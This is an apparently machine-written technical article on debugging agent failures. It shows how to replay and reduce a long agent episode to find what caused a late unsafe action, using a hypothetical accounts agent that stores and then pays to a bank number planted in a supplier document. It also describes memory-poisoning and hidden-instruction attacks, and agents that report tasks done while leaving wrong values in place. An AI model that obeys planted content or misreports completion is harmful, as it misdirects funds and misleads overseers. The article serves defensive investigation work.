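# Reducing a long failing agent episode to the steps and content that caused the unsafe action

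## What it means to find the cause of a late unsafe action

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It reads files, queries databases, writes notes or sends payments, and it chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. When an agent does something unsafe late in a long run, the cause may be a document it opened or a note it wrote dozens of steps earlier. Failure reduction means cutting from one such run whatever made no difference to the unsafe action, and establishing by experiment what caused it. The idea comes from software debugging, where programmers shrink a crashing input to the few lines that cause the crash. This is harder with agents because they behave differently from run to run and change the environment they act in.

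An episode is one complete run of an agent on a task. A step is one decision by the agent (its reasoning and action) and the observation it gets back, and the trajectory is the recorded sequence of steps. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that trajectories often exceed 40 steps when an agent resolves an issue in a software project, and that the effects of one flawed step near the start may appear only at the end.

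The history is everything from earlier steps that the agent can see when it decides. The environment state includes the files, databases, memory store and other facts of the world the agent acts on, whether or not the agent can see them. A false fact can drop out of the history, remain in the environment state, and later return to the history. Planted content is text or data that a tester or attacker puts into the environment to influence the agent.

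### A wrong payment in forty steps

In a hypothetical example, an accounts agent has to pay a month's supplier invoices. An attacker has inserted a line into one supplier's document that falsely announces a change of bank and gives the attacker's account number as the new one. The correct number is still in the company's supplier register, which the agent never opens.

| Step | What happens | Where the false number is now, besides the document |
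|---|---|---|
| 6 | The agent reads the supplier document | History |
| 9 | The agent saves the "new" bank details to its memory store | History, memory store |
| 22 | The software running the agent replaces the older history with a summary, which omits the number | Memory store |
| 31 | The agent looks up the supplier and retrieves the saved note | History, memory store |
| 37 | The agent pays the invoice into the attacker's account | History, memory store, bank records |

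At steps 38 to 40 the agent files the receipt and reports that the task is done. Nothing in the trajectory looks like an error.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested a case close to this one. It ran six current models as a back-office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, with false payout accounts and similar items planted in outside documents. Without a defense, planted items later led to a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick. Most of that difference arose when the models read the documents. Llama saved something to memory from all 108 distinct planted documents, while the other models saved much less, and an item saved to memory usually led to a wrong action.

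### Four places to put the cause

People investigating the payment could reasonably trace it to step 6, when the false number entered; step 9, when the agent stored it; somewhere between steps 31 and 37, when the agent decided to use it; or step 37, when the agent executed the payment. Each answer suggests a different repair: screening documents, restricting what may go into memory, making the agent consult the register before it settles on an account, or putting a check in front of the payment tool. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) similarly separate the phases of writing, storing, retrieving and executing, and observe that the best place to intervene may be in a different phase from the one where the attack began. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden in Memory* that getting a false memory written is necessary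 for the attack but not sufficient, since the system must also retrieve it and act on it.

Saving a note to memory often changes what it says. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, fed hedged remarks to two commercial memory products, and both rewrote them as confident facts every time. An access-control agent that read a flat statement that a user was an administrator wrongly granted 81% of requests. When the same claim included "probably", the rate fell to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. So if the supplier document had said that the bank details "may be changing", the save at step 9 could have made the error worse by removing the hedge, and a summary like the one at step 22 could do the same. Saving can also lose the source of the information. When Motwani withdrew every poisoned document at the end of the undefended runs, between 67% and 93% of the saved planted items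 stayed in memory, because the agent's notes had no record of where they came from.

The decision is the hardest of the four events to place at a particular step. Entry, storage and execution each leave a line in the log, but an agent may settle on an account at step 31, or at step 34 while matching invoices, without writing anything that records the choice. To find the point of commitment, an investigator has to restore the episode at successive steps and let the agent decide again from each one. The point of commitment is the last step at which a fresh decision still has a measurable chance of avoiding the failure.

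The remaining candidate, the executing step, is usually the wrong answer, though most people look there first. By step 37 the agent has one account number in view and an invoice to pay. If it decides again from there, it will very probably pay the same account. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, calls the refund tool and then sends the customer a courteous reply. The refund call only carries out a decision made in the step before. Blocking one bad account number at step 37 would leave the route from document to payment open for the next one.

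*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, agrees with the labeled "decisive step" 67% to 96% of the time. This appears to be evidence that the last step is usually the cause, but the paper traces the agreement to how people wrote the labels. In its own corpus of customer-service episodes, most failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up, and by convention the label marks the point where it did so. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did about as well as chance.

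Their replay test looks for the earliest change to the database after which the correct result can no longer be reached. For the accounts assistant that is step 37, the executing step, since a perfect agent taking over at step 36 could still pay the genuine account. Someone designing a payment check needs to know this, but it doesn't explain why this agent was about to pay the wrong account.

Other definitions point to a different step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) picks the earliest step at which substituting the ideal action, then letting the same agents continue, would turn failure into success. That is plausibly step 9, where the agent could have declined to save an unverified number. *AgentRx* (2026) uses the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, which also suggests step 9 if the annotator counts the save as a failure. Much of the disagreement about which step is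 the cause is disagreement about which definition to use.

### How far errors precede their symptoms

The best figures on the delay come from coding agents. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 trajectories, 1,184 of them failures, from seven models working on command-line tasks. For each failure they marked the decisive error, the step after which they saw no further recovery ("lock-in"), and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16 among runs that had one.

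The median gap between error and lock-in was one step, but the gap varied widely. In 39% of failures there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Subtracting the median error step from the median lock-in step gives five steps, which overstates the time an agent typically has to recover and doesn't show this variation.

One case shows what a silent error looks like. At step 2, an agent tried to move into a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, the agent had committed to building a website in the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the version-control tool reported that there was no repository there.

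These numbers are only a rough guide to unsafe actions, because they describe ordinary failures by models from 2025 and early 2026 at the latest, with no attacker involved. An unsafe action such as a wrong payment may produce no visible sign inside the episode, and the first symptom could be a supplier's phone call weeks later. The bigger problem is that the annotators worked in hindsight. A language model drafted the labels and two people checked each failed run, with high agreement, but that agreement does not show that the marked step affected the outcome.

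In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used another set of coding tasks to test whether the step marked as the first mistake lowers the agent's chance of success. They restarted an agent many times from intermediate points of 47 failed runs and measured how often it succeeded from each. Four strong models had read the same runs and marked the first mistake. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 marked steps that the team measured. It seems safe enough to plan around the general finding that errors come well before their symptoms, but finding the exact step in any one episode requires an experiment.

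### Counterfactuals, necessity and sufficiency

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the note had been missing from memory, the agent would not have paid the wrong account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the best-known account of causes in these terms, which David Lewis published in 1973. In his account, one event depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other. To judge such a claim, Lewis keeps the past as it was until just before the change and lets events unfold from there.

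With software, we can run the counterfactual. A fork is a new continuation started from a restored intermediate point of a recorded episode. If we restore the accounts assistant at step 31, remove the note from memory and let the agent continue, we can observe what it does without the note. Cleve and Zeller write about debugging in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* that reading a run can rule a cause out, but "only testing can show its presence".

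Because of chance, an agent restored to the same point may pay the attacker in one continuation and query the invoice in the next. Lewis's later version allows for this by requiring only that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. The quantity to compare for agents is therefore the failure rate, which is the share of repeated continuations from the same point that end in the same unsafe action.

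A cause is necessary if the failure would not have happened without it, and sufficient if adding it would produce the failure. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines a probability for each. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in cases where the cause and effect both occurred, the effect would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in cases where neither occurred, introducing the cause would have produced the effect.

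Suppose the true failure rate from step 31 is 90% with the note and 5% without it. We can't observe the same random draw both with and without the note, so these rates only bound the probabilities that the note was necessary or sufficient for failure. With the note, 90 of every 100 continuations fail. At most 5 of those would have failed without it, so the note was necessary in at least 85 of 90 failures, or 94%. Without the note, 95 of every 100 continuations end well. At least 85 of those would have failed with it, so the note is sufficient in at least 85 of 95 cases, or 89%.

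Both figures hold only when an invoice is due, the lookup works, and the agent does not open the register. Kwon's access-control agent stopped making wrong grants, on all three models tested, once it had a reliable directory to compare the memory with. By the counterfactual standard, the missing check is also a cause. Deleting steps cannot reveal it, because no step in the trajectory corresponds to it. To find it, someone has to add the check and run the episode again.

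Removing content can also hide a real cause. If the agent finds no note at step 31, it might reopen the supplier document, read the same false number and make the same payment. The note would then seem irrelevant, even though it misled the agent in the recorded episode. Philosophers call this preemption. Single removals can also mislead, in a different way, when causes produce the action only in combination.

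### The smallest case and a 1-minimal one

The second task is to shorten the episode. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* distinguishes two targets. A case is the smallest possible if no smaller selection from the original still fails. Guaranteeing this generally means trying every selection, and 40 steps allow 2⁴⁰ of them, about 1.1 trillion. At a minute per trial, that would take roughly two million years, even without repeating trials to allow for chance. A case is 1-minimal if removing any single remaining part makes the failure disappear, which is a much weaker requirement. Checking this for a case with ten parts takes ten removals, and ddmin, the standard search algorithm, is designed to end with such a case. Cleve and Zeller used ddmin to reduce 95 recorded user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser to 3, in 39 test runs.

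A 1-minimal case can still contain steps that aren't needed to reproduce the failure. For example, the accounts assistant might open a payment batch at step 12 and close it at step 14. Deleting only step 12 makes the closing command halt the episode with an error, while deleting only step 14 leaves the batch open, which blocks all later payments. Either deletion prevents the wrong payment, so both steps look essential, but the failure would still occur if both were deleted together.

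An episode can also be reduced too far. If the agent reads the supplier document and pays at once, the episode is shorter than any that involves memory and ends in the same wrong payment. But it no longer includes the save and the retrieval, so a team repairing the memory store couldn't use it to test their fix.

An investigation should produce a short episode that still fails and a verified statement of what in that episode matters. The episode should preferably be 1-minimal, and other people should be able to rerun it. The statement should be backed by failure rates with and without each item. For the accounts assistant, it might be that replacing the stored account number with the genuine one at step 31 cuts wrong payments from 90% to 5%, while removing the rest of the note has no measurable effect. A 1-minimal episode alone shows only that each remaining step is needed in the reduced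 version. It does not show whether the original 40-step episode depended on that step, or whether the agent responded to the number itself or to the confident wording around it. Without an episode to rerun, nobody can check the statement again once the model changes.

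## Recording an episode so that it can be restored and replayed

To fork the accounts assistant's episode at step 31, an investigator needs the exact input the model received and the state of the environment at that step. A readable transcript is not enough, because it usually omits the tool definitions and settings sent to the model with the messages. It also has no copy of the supplier register, which the agent never opened in the original episode but might open in a fork.

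### What to capture at each step

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder whose log is a reasonable minimum for agents that work on files. For each model call, it records the messages, the model's settings, the tool definitions and the response. For each tool call, it records the tool's name, its arguments, the result and any error. Every record also references saved versions of the working directory from before and after the call, so each model input is paired with the files as they were at that moment. Attaching a recorder can take little work. In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) connected a debugger that logs model calls, tool calls and file changes to three coding agents by editing 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

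The model input can include material that people never see. Anthropic returns its Claude models' reasoning with an encrypted copy attached. When the agent uses tools, the developer must send this copy back unchanged in later requests, so a log of only the visible text can't reproduce the input. Anthropic's servers now also check that the system prompt, tools and messages match the ones that produced the reasoning. If an investigator edits the history, the request fails unless they opt to have the reasoning removed. In a counterfactual replay, if the edited fork has lost its earlier reasoning but the unedited control hasn't, the two differ in more than the edit, so the investigator should remove the same reasoning from the control.

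The log should record the settings sent to the provider. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analyzed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on simulated financial tasks. For the Anthropic models, the logs listed a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next word, but the requests had left the temperature out, so the provider's default applied. The software also filled in a default decision whenever it could not find a valid one in the model's answer, and the logs do not mark which decisions were defaults. Someone investigating an unsafe action from such a log could blame the model for a choice that the surrounding program made. Recording the raw response alongside the program's interpretation of it avoids this mistake.

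The recording also has to cover the environment state, including anything that exists only inside running programs. *TenonAgent* (2026) gives conditions under which saved files are enough to rebuild a sandbox, the isolated system in which an agent's commands run. Each action must run as a fresh process and finish before the save. Later actions must not depend on a background program or an open connection, and all persistent state must be in designated directories. The agent's history must be stored outside the sandbox. If the agent starts a server that it will need later, the system keeps the sandbox running instead of rebuilding it.

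Clocks and random numbers are easy to forget because no file contains them. A program usually takes its random numbers from a fixed sequence determined by a starting value called the seed. Resuming the program faithfully requires both the seed and a count of how many numbers the program has already used.

### Three ways back to an intermediate point

An investigator can restore a saved snapshot, rerun the recorded actions from the start, or give the agent recorded or simulated tool results instead of using a real environment.

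| Method | Cost | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | Storage for each step; from milliseconds to a few seconds per restore | Leaves out state that nobody thought to save |
| Re-execute the recorded actions | Time that grows with the number of steps | Tools may answer differently the second time; real side effects happen again |
| Feed back tool results | Almost nothing if recorded; a model call for each simulated result | No recording exists for a new question; a simulated answer may be false |

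Snapshots have become very fast. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, observed that only about 12% of a coding agent's process memory and 0.005% of the file data change from one step to the next. Their system saves only these changes. A checkpoint takes about 11 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the model, and a restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. On the same workload, restores took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds in two sandboxes that restore whole virtual machines. Copying the files back, restarting the agent and re-executing its actions took 14.2 seconds, of which copying was only 4%.

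An investigator who wants 20 continuations from each of the accounts assistant's 40 steps needs 800 restores. At these speeds, the restores would take 1.5 seconds with DeltaBox, 6 to 9 minutes with the virtual machines, and just over 3 hours with re-execution. The model calls in the 800 continuations will probably take longer than any of these, so accuracy matters more than speed when choosing a restore method.

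A snapshot has to restore files and process memory together. If only the files are restored, a program that is still running holds contents in memory that no longer match them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, ran into this problem in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps for testing agents. They restored its databases by copying the files back, but the copies had no effect because AppWorld was still using database connections held in memory. No error appeared, and they noticed only because they had compared the restored contents with the originals.

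File snapshots have smaller gaps too. AgentRewind leaves password files as they are, deletes caches, and loses empty directories and most file permissions. If the working directory is a code repository, a restore returns the files to their earlier state but not the version history. An agent that reads this history after a restore could find a record of what it did later in the original run.

None of these systems can undo an effect on an outside service. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) rolled an agent back to just before an irreversible action on a simulated service. The service carried out the action twice in all 10 trials with a rollback and in none of the 10 without one. A bank can normally recognize a repeated payment by its reference number, but an agent that repeats the decision after a rollback writes a new reference, so the bank treats the payment as new. If the accounts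 assistant's forks had access to the real bank, every fork that reproduced the failure would send the attacker more money.

Re-execution rebuilds memory, caches and random streams, so it can recover state that a snapshot would miss. It depends on the tools returning the same results again, which has to be checked. Min and colleagues rebuilt 590 intermediate states by re-execution and compared a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the recorded actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that matching hashes prove only that the instructions were the same. The hash would not change if a tool returned a different result the second time.

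Recorded results work well up to the fork because the agent is, by definition, making the same calls as in the recording. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, note an exception for calls that read hidden state, such as a clock or a database. After the fork, the recordings soon run out. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp let a hosted model regenerate its calls, 52 of 56 had already left the recorded path. Khatchadourian therefore asks for an explicit rule for calls with no match. The replay could stop, return an error, or have a language model write a plausible answer.

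The last option is risky in this kind of investigation. Suppose a fork of the accounts assistant opens the supplier register, and the only account number in the simulating model's context is the attacker's. The model may well put that number in the simulated register, and the agent would then pay the attacker despite making the check that should have prevented the payment. Simulated results can help to generate hypotheses with little effort, but an important finding needs confirmation in the real environment or a faithful copy.

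Investigators also need to know what a replay tool does with an edit. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder with a stated guarantee for each replay mode. In its experimental mode for counterfactuals, a substituted model response reaches the program being rerun, but a substituted tool result changes only the saved output. An investigator who replaced the supplier document in this mode would see the same payment again and could wrongly conclude that the document did not matter.

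### Identical snapshots that replayed differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a snapshot that passes an identity check also replays correctly. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools. They took 24 intermediate states from tasks in six domains, with few or many slots to fill, at one third or two thirds of the way through a task. A fixed script with access to the right answers continued every run, making up to ten attempts at each slot, so that variation in the model's behavior would not affect the result.

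The researchers' identity check restored five copies of a snapshot and compared their hashes. With the environment's random tool failures switched off, every state passed, and the check caught all 45 deliberately introduced errors. The researchers then made tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 0.05 or 0.20, and gave each state its own seed.

| Comparison | States that differed at a failure rate of 0.05 | At 0.20 |
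|---|---|---|
| Live run against a fresh run with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run against a state rebuilt by re-executing the recorded actions | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run against a restored snapshot, in a process started with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Live run against a snapshot restored with its random-stream position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Five restored copies against one another, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
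| Final grades, under any method | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots held every field that the hash covered, but not the position in the random stream. For example, the stream might begin 0.62, 0.11, 0.85, 0.34, 0.57, 0.07, with a tool call failing whenever its number is below 0.20. If the live run has used three numbers by the time of the snapshot, its next two calls succeed and the third fails. A restored copy has the right seed but starts from the beginning of the stream, so its second call fails instead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that runs with unrelated random numbers would have differed in about 45% and 84% of states. The restored copies differed from the live run in 38% and 83%, so they were about as different from it as an unrelated run would have been.

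Comparing the copies with one another missed the problem because all five started from the same wrong position. Setting a seed is normally good practice, but here it hid the error by making the copies agree. When the experimenters restored the copies without a seed, the copies disagreed among themselves in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, which would have revealed a problem. With a seed, the error could be found only by comparing the copies with a separately executed run, either the live one or one rebuilt from the recorded actions.

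Final grades missed it for a different reason. The script retried failed calls until they succeeded, so every run ended with the right answers however many calls had failed. Khatchadourian's records show that comparing only final decisions can also miss differences between runs of real models. On a task of repairing faulty financial data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only one also called the tool that escalates to a human.

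The 24-state experiment used a script instead of a model, so it does not measure how often a missing random stream would change an agent's decisions. The script retried when a payment failed, but an agent may look up the account again or try another route. The counts of 9 and 20 are also not rates to expect elsewhere, because the experimenters chose the states deliberately. Those counts come from the version with one seed per state. The experimenters added it after seeing counts of 18 and 24 with one fixed seed for all the states, and later made it their main version. Both versions support the same conclusion.

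### What a replay certificate measures

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains a failure by replay should report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored states agree with a reference run when the same fixed procedure continues both. The investigator sets the required rate in advance. A certificate covers only what the procedure tests, so if the procedure never opens the supplier register, the certificate does not cover the register. None of the replay methods they examined reported such a measurement. Shah came closest by calling for an "action-match rate", but gave no figure for it.

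How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the claim it supports. In exact replay, a deterministic procedure and restored random streams reproduce the continuation bit for bit. Agreement in distribution is weaker. Individual continuations differ because they use fresh randomness, but each outcome has the same probability from the restored state as from the original. An investigator needs only agreement in distribution to claim that removing the note lowers the failure rate from 90% to 5%. Exact replay is necessary for claims about the recorded run itself, for example that a random bank error at step 34 caused that run to make the wrong payment.

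Agreement in distribution takes more work to establish because it needs repeated continuations on both sides, and the live episode happened only once. One solution is to rebuild the state at step 31 several times by re-execution, let the agent continue from each rebuilt state, and compare the failure rate with the rate from restored snapshots. If the agent rarely repeats the unsafe action from an unedited snapshot, either the snapshot is missing something or the recorded episode was a rare outcome. An exact check of the environment with a fixed script can help show which.

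The number of runs also needs reporting, because more runs are less likely to all agree. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs of this agent will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time.

The certificate is needed even when there is an unedited control. If both forks start from the same restored state, any difference beyond chance comes from the edit, even when the snapshot is faulty. But the result then describes the restored state, which may not be the situation in which the agent made the wrong payment. The comparison with a live or rebuilt run connects the experiment to the incident.

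### Hosted models and repeatable output

The model, like the environment, can vary between runs, and the investigator has little control over this variation when the model is hosted. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three identical requests, with the same seed, to a model on an outside company's servers. They could compare four pairs of calls, and none matched. On a serving path they controlled, all 34 calls matched, as did both complete episodes.

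Four pairs is a tiny sample, and the outside service may have ignored the seed. Still, the providers don't guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" when developers keep the seed and every other setting the same. Microsoft's *reproducible output* page warns that responses can vary even when the seed and the system fingerprint, a code for the provider's configuration, both match.

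A model can give different outputs when an episode is rerun, even with the temperature set to zero. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, traced the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). The team ran models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always taking the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). With one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of math problems, more than 90% of the answers diverged somewhere when the computation used BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% when it used the 32-bit format FP32.

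Very small differences between runs can change what the model writes. At one point in an answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know". All the text after that word can then differ, including an agent's next action.

People who run their own models can remove the variation if they accept higher memory use or slower computation. One way is to use FP32, which doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and computes in 32. Another approach fixes the order of the additions whatever the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that this makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower on one type of processor, and presents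 a method that gives identical bits across types. Small experiments can use a less resource-intensive option, a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed, which Shah found replays exactly.

With a hosted model, the best an investigator can do is store every response, replay the stored responses up to the fork, and measure failure rates over repeated continuations after it. The unedited control should run at the same time as the edited forks, because providers change their models over time and an older control may have come from a different model.

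### A checklist for the accounts assistant

For the wrong payment at step 37, the recording and the checks on it would go as follows.

1. Store every request to the model as sent and every response as received, including encrypted reasoning. If a model writes the summary at step 22, record that call too, and keep the history that the summary replaced.
2. Store the model's name and version, the settings in the request itself, and any fingerprint the provider returns.
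3. Store each tool call with its arguments, result and errors, and keep retries separate from first attempts. The full text of the supplier document at step 6 and the note retrieved at step 31 matter most here.
4. At the end of each step, once all commands have finished, save the working files, the memory store, the invoice list and the supplier register together. The register belongs in the snapshot because a fork may open it.
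5. Save the time and make every fork start from it. An invoice that was due the next day will be long overdue in a fork run a month later, and the agent may treat it differently.
6. Save the position of every random stream, including those that generate payment references or simulated bank errors.
7. Before running any fork, put a simulated bank in place of the real one and include its ledger in the snapshots. Do the same for outgoing email and single-use approvals.
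8. Restore the state before step 31 and execute the recorded actions from steps 31 to 40 on it, without the model. Every result should match the recording. Then run a script that also opens the supplier register, both on the snapshot and on a state rebuilt from step 1, and compare the results call by call.
9. Let the agent continue several times from the unedited snapshot. If it seldom pays the attacker, find out why before editing anything.

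## Deciding whether a changed episode still fails

In every later stage of the investigation, the investigator changes something in the episode, lets the agent continue, and checks whether the accounts assistant still pays the attacker. A search that shortens the episode may repeat this test dozens of times and use each result to choose what to remove next, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Some mistakes come from chance, because a few runs can be unrepresentative. Others come from the outcome checker, the rule or grader used to decide whether a continuation ended in the failure under study.

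### Which failure counts

A search can switch from one bug to another without anyone noticing. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into C, and uses delta debugging to shorten the inputs on which a translation fails. In its example, a program crashes on the input "abc" because of one fault and on "ab" because of another, while "a" works. The search starts from "abc" and deletes the "c". The program still crashes, so the search keeps "ab" and can no longer find the original fault.

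They work around this by attempting repairs with the full input first and shortening it only in the final round. This may repair the original bug, but the shortened input can still trigger a different one. An investigator who has to explain a particular incident should make the checker test for that specific failure.

For the accounts assistant, "the task failed" is too broad a rule. Without step 31, the agent might find no account number and leave the invoice unpaid, which also counts as a failed task, so the checker would accept the deletion. A better rule checks whether the simulated bank's ledger shows a payment for this invoice to the attacker's account. The rule should ignore details that vary harmlessly, such as the payment reference, or hardly any continuation will match. A team that wants to repair the memory store can also require that the agent retrieved the number from memory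 before paying, which stops the search from removing the memory.

When a failed episode is rerun, it often fails in a different way. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks and reran each task three times from the start. The recorded failure recurred in 68% of the reruns. When they gave each failed task up to three fresh attempts with no guidance, only 6.90% of the failures turned into successes, so most of the reruns that did not repeat the recorded failure must have failed in some other way.

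The definition should also say how to treat other unsafe behavior. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026), a security test for agents, scores it separately. Its grader decides whether the agent brought about the specific risk under test, and also rates the whole run for safety from 1 to 5. Among tests in which none of three runs triggered the target risk, 14% still scored below 4. If a fork of the accounts assistant emails the supplier register to a stranger, that deserves its own investigation but doesn't count as reproducing the wrong payment.

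Some continuations have no outcome, for example because the sandbox ran out of memory. Shen and colleagues reran these instead of counting them as successes or failures. If an edit breaks the episode every time, the investigator should mark it as untestable.

### Rules and model graders

When the failure is visible in the environment state, a rule is usually the better checker. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, simulate the back office of an online shop and compare its final state with the expected one, checking refunds to the cent, cancellations, stock movements and required emails. They also tested the checker on 720 generated tasks. A solver that knew the right answers passed every task, and an agent that did nothing failed every task. A similar test for the accounts assistant would run the rule on the recorded ledger, a ledger with the genuine payment, and an empty ledger.

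The agent's own report is a poor test of whether a changed episode still fails. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) started from 1,350 episodes in a simulated environment. Agents declared the task done in 1,074 of them, and in 393 of those the environment held a wrong value that the agent had set and received confirmation for.

Some failures, such as an email that misleads a supplier, depend on meaning, so rules don't work for them and a model grader may be the only practical choice. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read each full run and told it to count a risk as triggered only if observable actions had realized it. On 200 runs that people had labeled without seeing the grader's verdicts, the grader raised five false alarms and missed two real cases.

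Errors at that rate would barely change a measured failure rate if they were random. But a reduction search tries many candidates and keeps those the grader labels as failures, so it tends to keep episodes that the grader has wrongly labeled. Repeating the run doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time. A person should therefore read at least some runs of the final reduced episode.

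Graders can also miss a failure that did recur. Luan and colleagues used language models to judge whether a rerun had repeated the original failure, by comparing the location and type of the two failures. They audited 72 of these judgments and confirmed five errors, all of them real reproductions that the judge had labeled as different failures. In a reduction, this error makes unneeded material look necessary, so the episode stays longer than it needs to be.

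### How often a few runs mislead

Agents often take an unsafe action in some runs of a test but not others. Ma and colleagues ran each of their tests three times on 11 agents. Their measure RTR@k ("risk trigger rate") is the share of test cases in which at least k of the three runs triggered the target risk. On the 726 cases with attacks designed specifically for agents, RTR@1 averaged 47.4% and RTR@3 averaged 21.8%, so more than half of the cases that triggered at all did so in only one or two runs. Three runs give little information about any single case. A case with a true trigger rate of 0.7 triggers in all three runs only 34% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.2 triggers at least once 49% of the time.

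Suppose the accounts assistant, restarted just before it reads the supplier document, pays the attacker in 70% of continuations. This is lower than the 90% from step 31 because the agent does not always save the number. If the investigator deletes a step that makes no difference, the true rate stays at 70%, but an investigator who relies on a single run will wrongly conclude 30% of the time that the failure has gone. Using the majority result of five runs reduces this error rate to 16%. If the deletion instead cuts the true rate to 20%, an investigator using the majority of five will still judge that the episode fails 6% of the time.

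The table below applies these error rates to a search with 40 tests. In 30 of them the removal leaves the failure rate at 0.7, and in the other 10 it lowers the failure rate to 0.2.

| Runs per test | Failures needed for "still fails" | Harmless removal rejected | Damaging removal accepted | Chance that all 40 answers are right | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 20% | Less than 0.001% | 40 |
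| 5 | 3 | 16% | 6% | 0.3% | 200 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.7% | 3.3% | 17% | 400 |
| 33 | 15 | 0.09% | 0.08% | 97% | 1,320 |

With five runs per test, the search will on average reject about five harmless removals, and there is a 45% chance that it will accept at least one damaging removal. Accepting a damaging removal is the worse mistake, because the search then continues from an episode that fails only 20% of the time, and almost every further removal will seem to have stopped the failure. Rejecting a harmless removal leaves an unnecessary step in the episode, which a later pass can try to remove again. An investigator with a limited budget should therefore set a stricter limit on wrong acceptances than on wrong rejections.

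The 33 runs in the last row come from dividing an overall error allowance of 5% among the 40 tests, which leaves 0.125% for each. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether an agent has become worse, recommends Holm's correction, which needs less evidence for the same protection but ranks all the results before judging any of them. Simple division fits a search better because a search has to act on each result before it can choose the next test.

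The table assumes the original failure rate is known, but in practice it is also an estimate. If 7 of 10 unedited continuations fail, the 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 89% (by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples). If 70 of 100 fail, it runs from 60% to 78%. Every later test depends on this rate, so it is worth estimating from more runs than any single candidate gets.

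When both rates are estimates, Bhardwaj gives an approximate number of runs for each side of the comparison:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the chosen error levels (1.645 for 5%). With both error levels at 5%, distinguishing 0.7 from 0.2 takes 17 runs of each version of the episode. Distinguishing 0.7 from 0.5 takes 125, and 0.7 from 0.6 takes almost 490. A search can therefore find the main causes of a failure in a manageable number of runs, but detecting small contributions one step at a time usually takes too many.

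### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A fixed number of runs is wasteful, because the answer is often clear early. If the first eight continuations all pay the attacker, the remaining 25 are very unlikely to change the answer. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test makes it valid to stop early by setting the stopping rule in advance.

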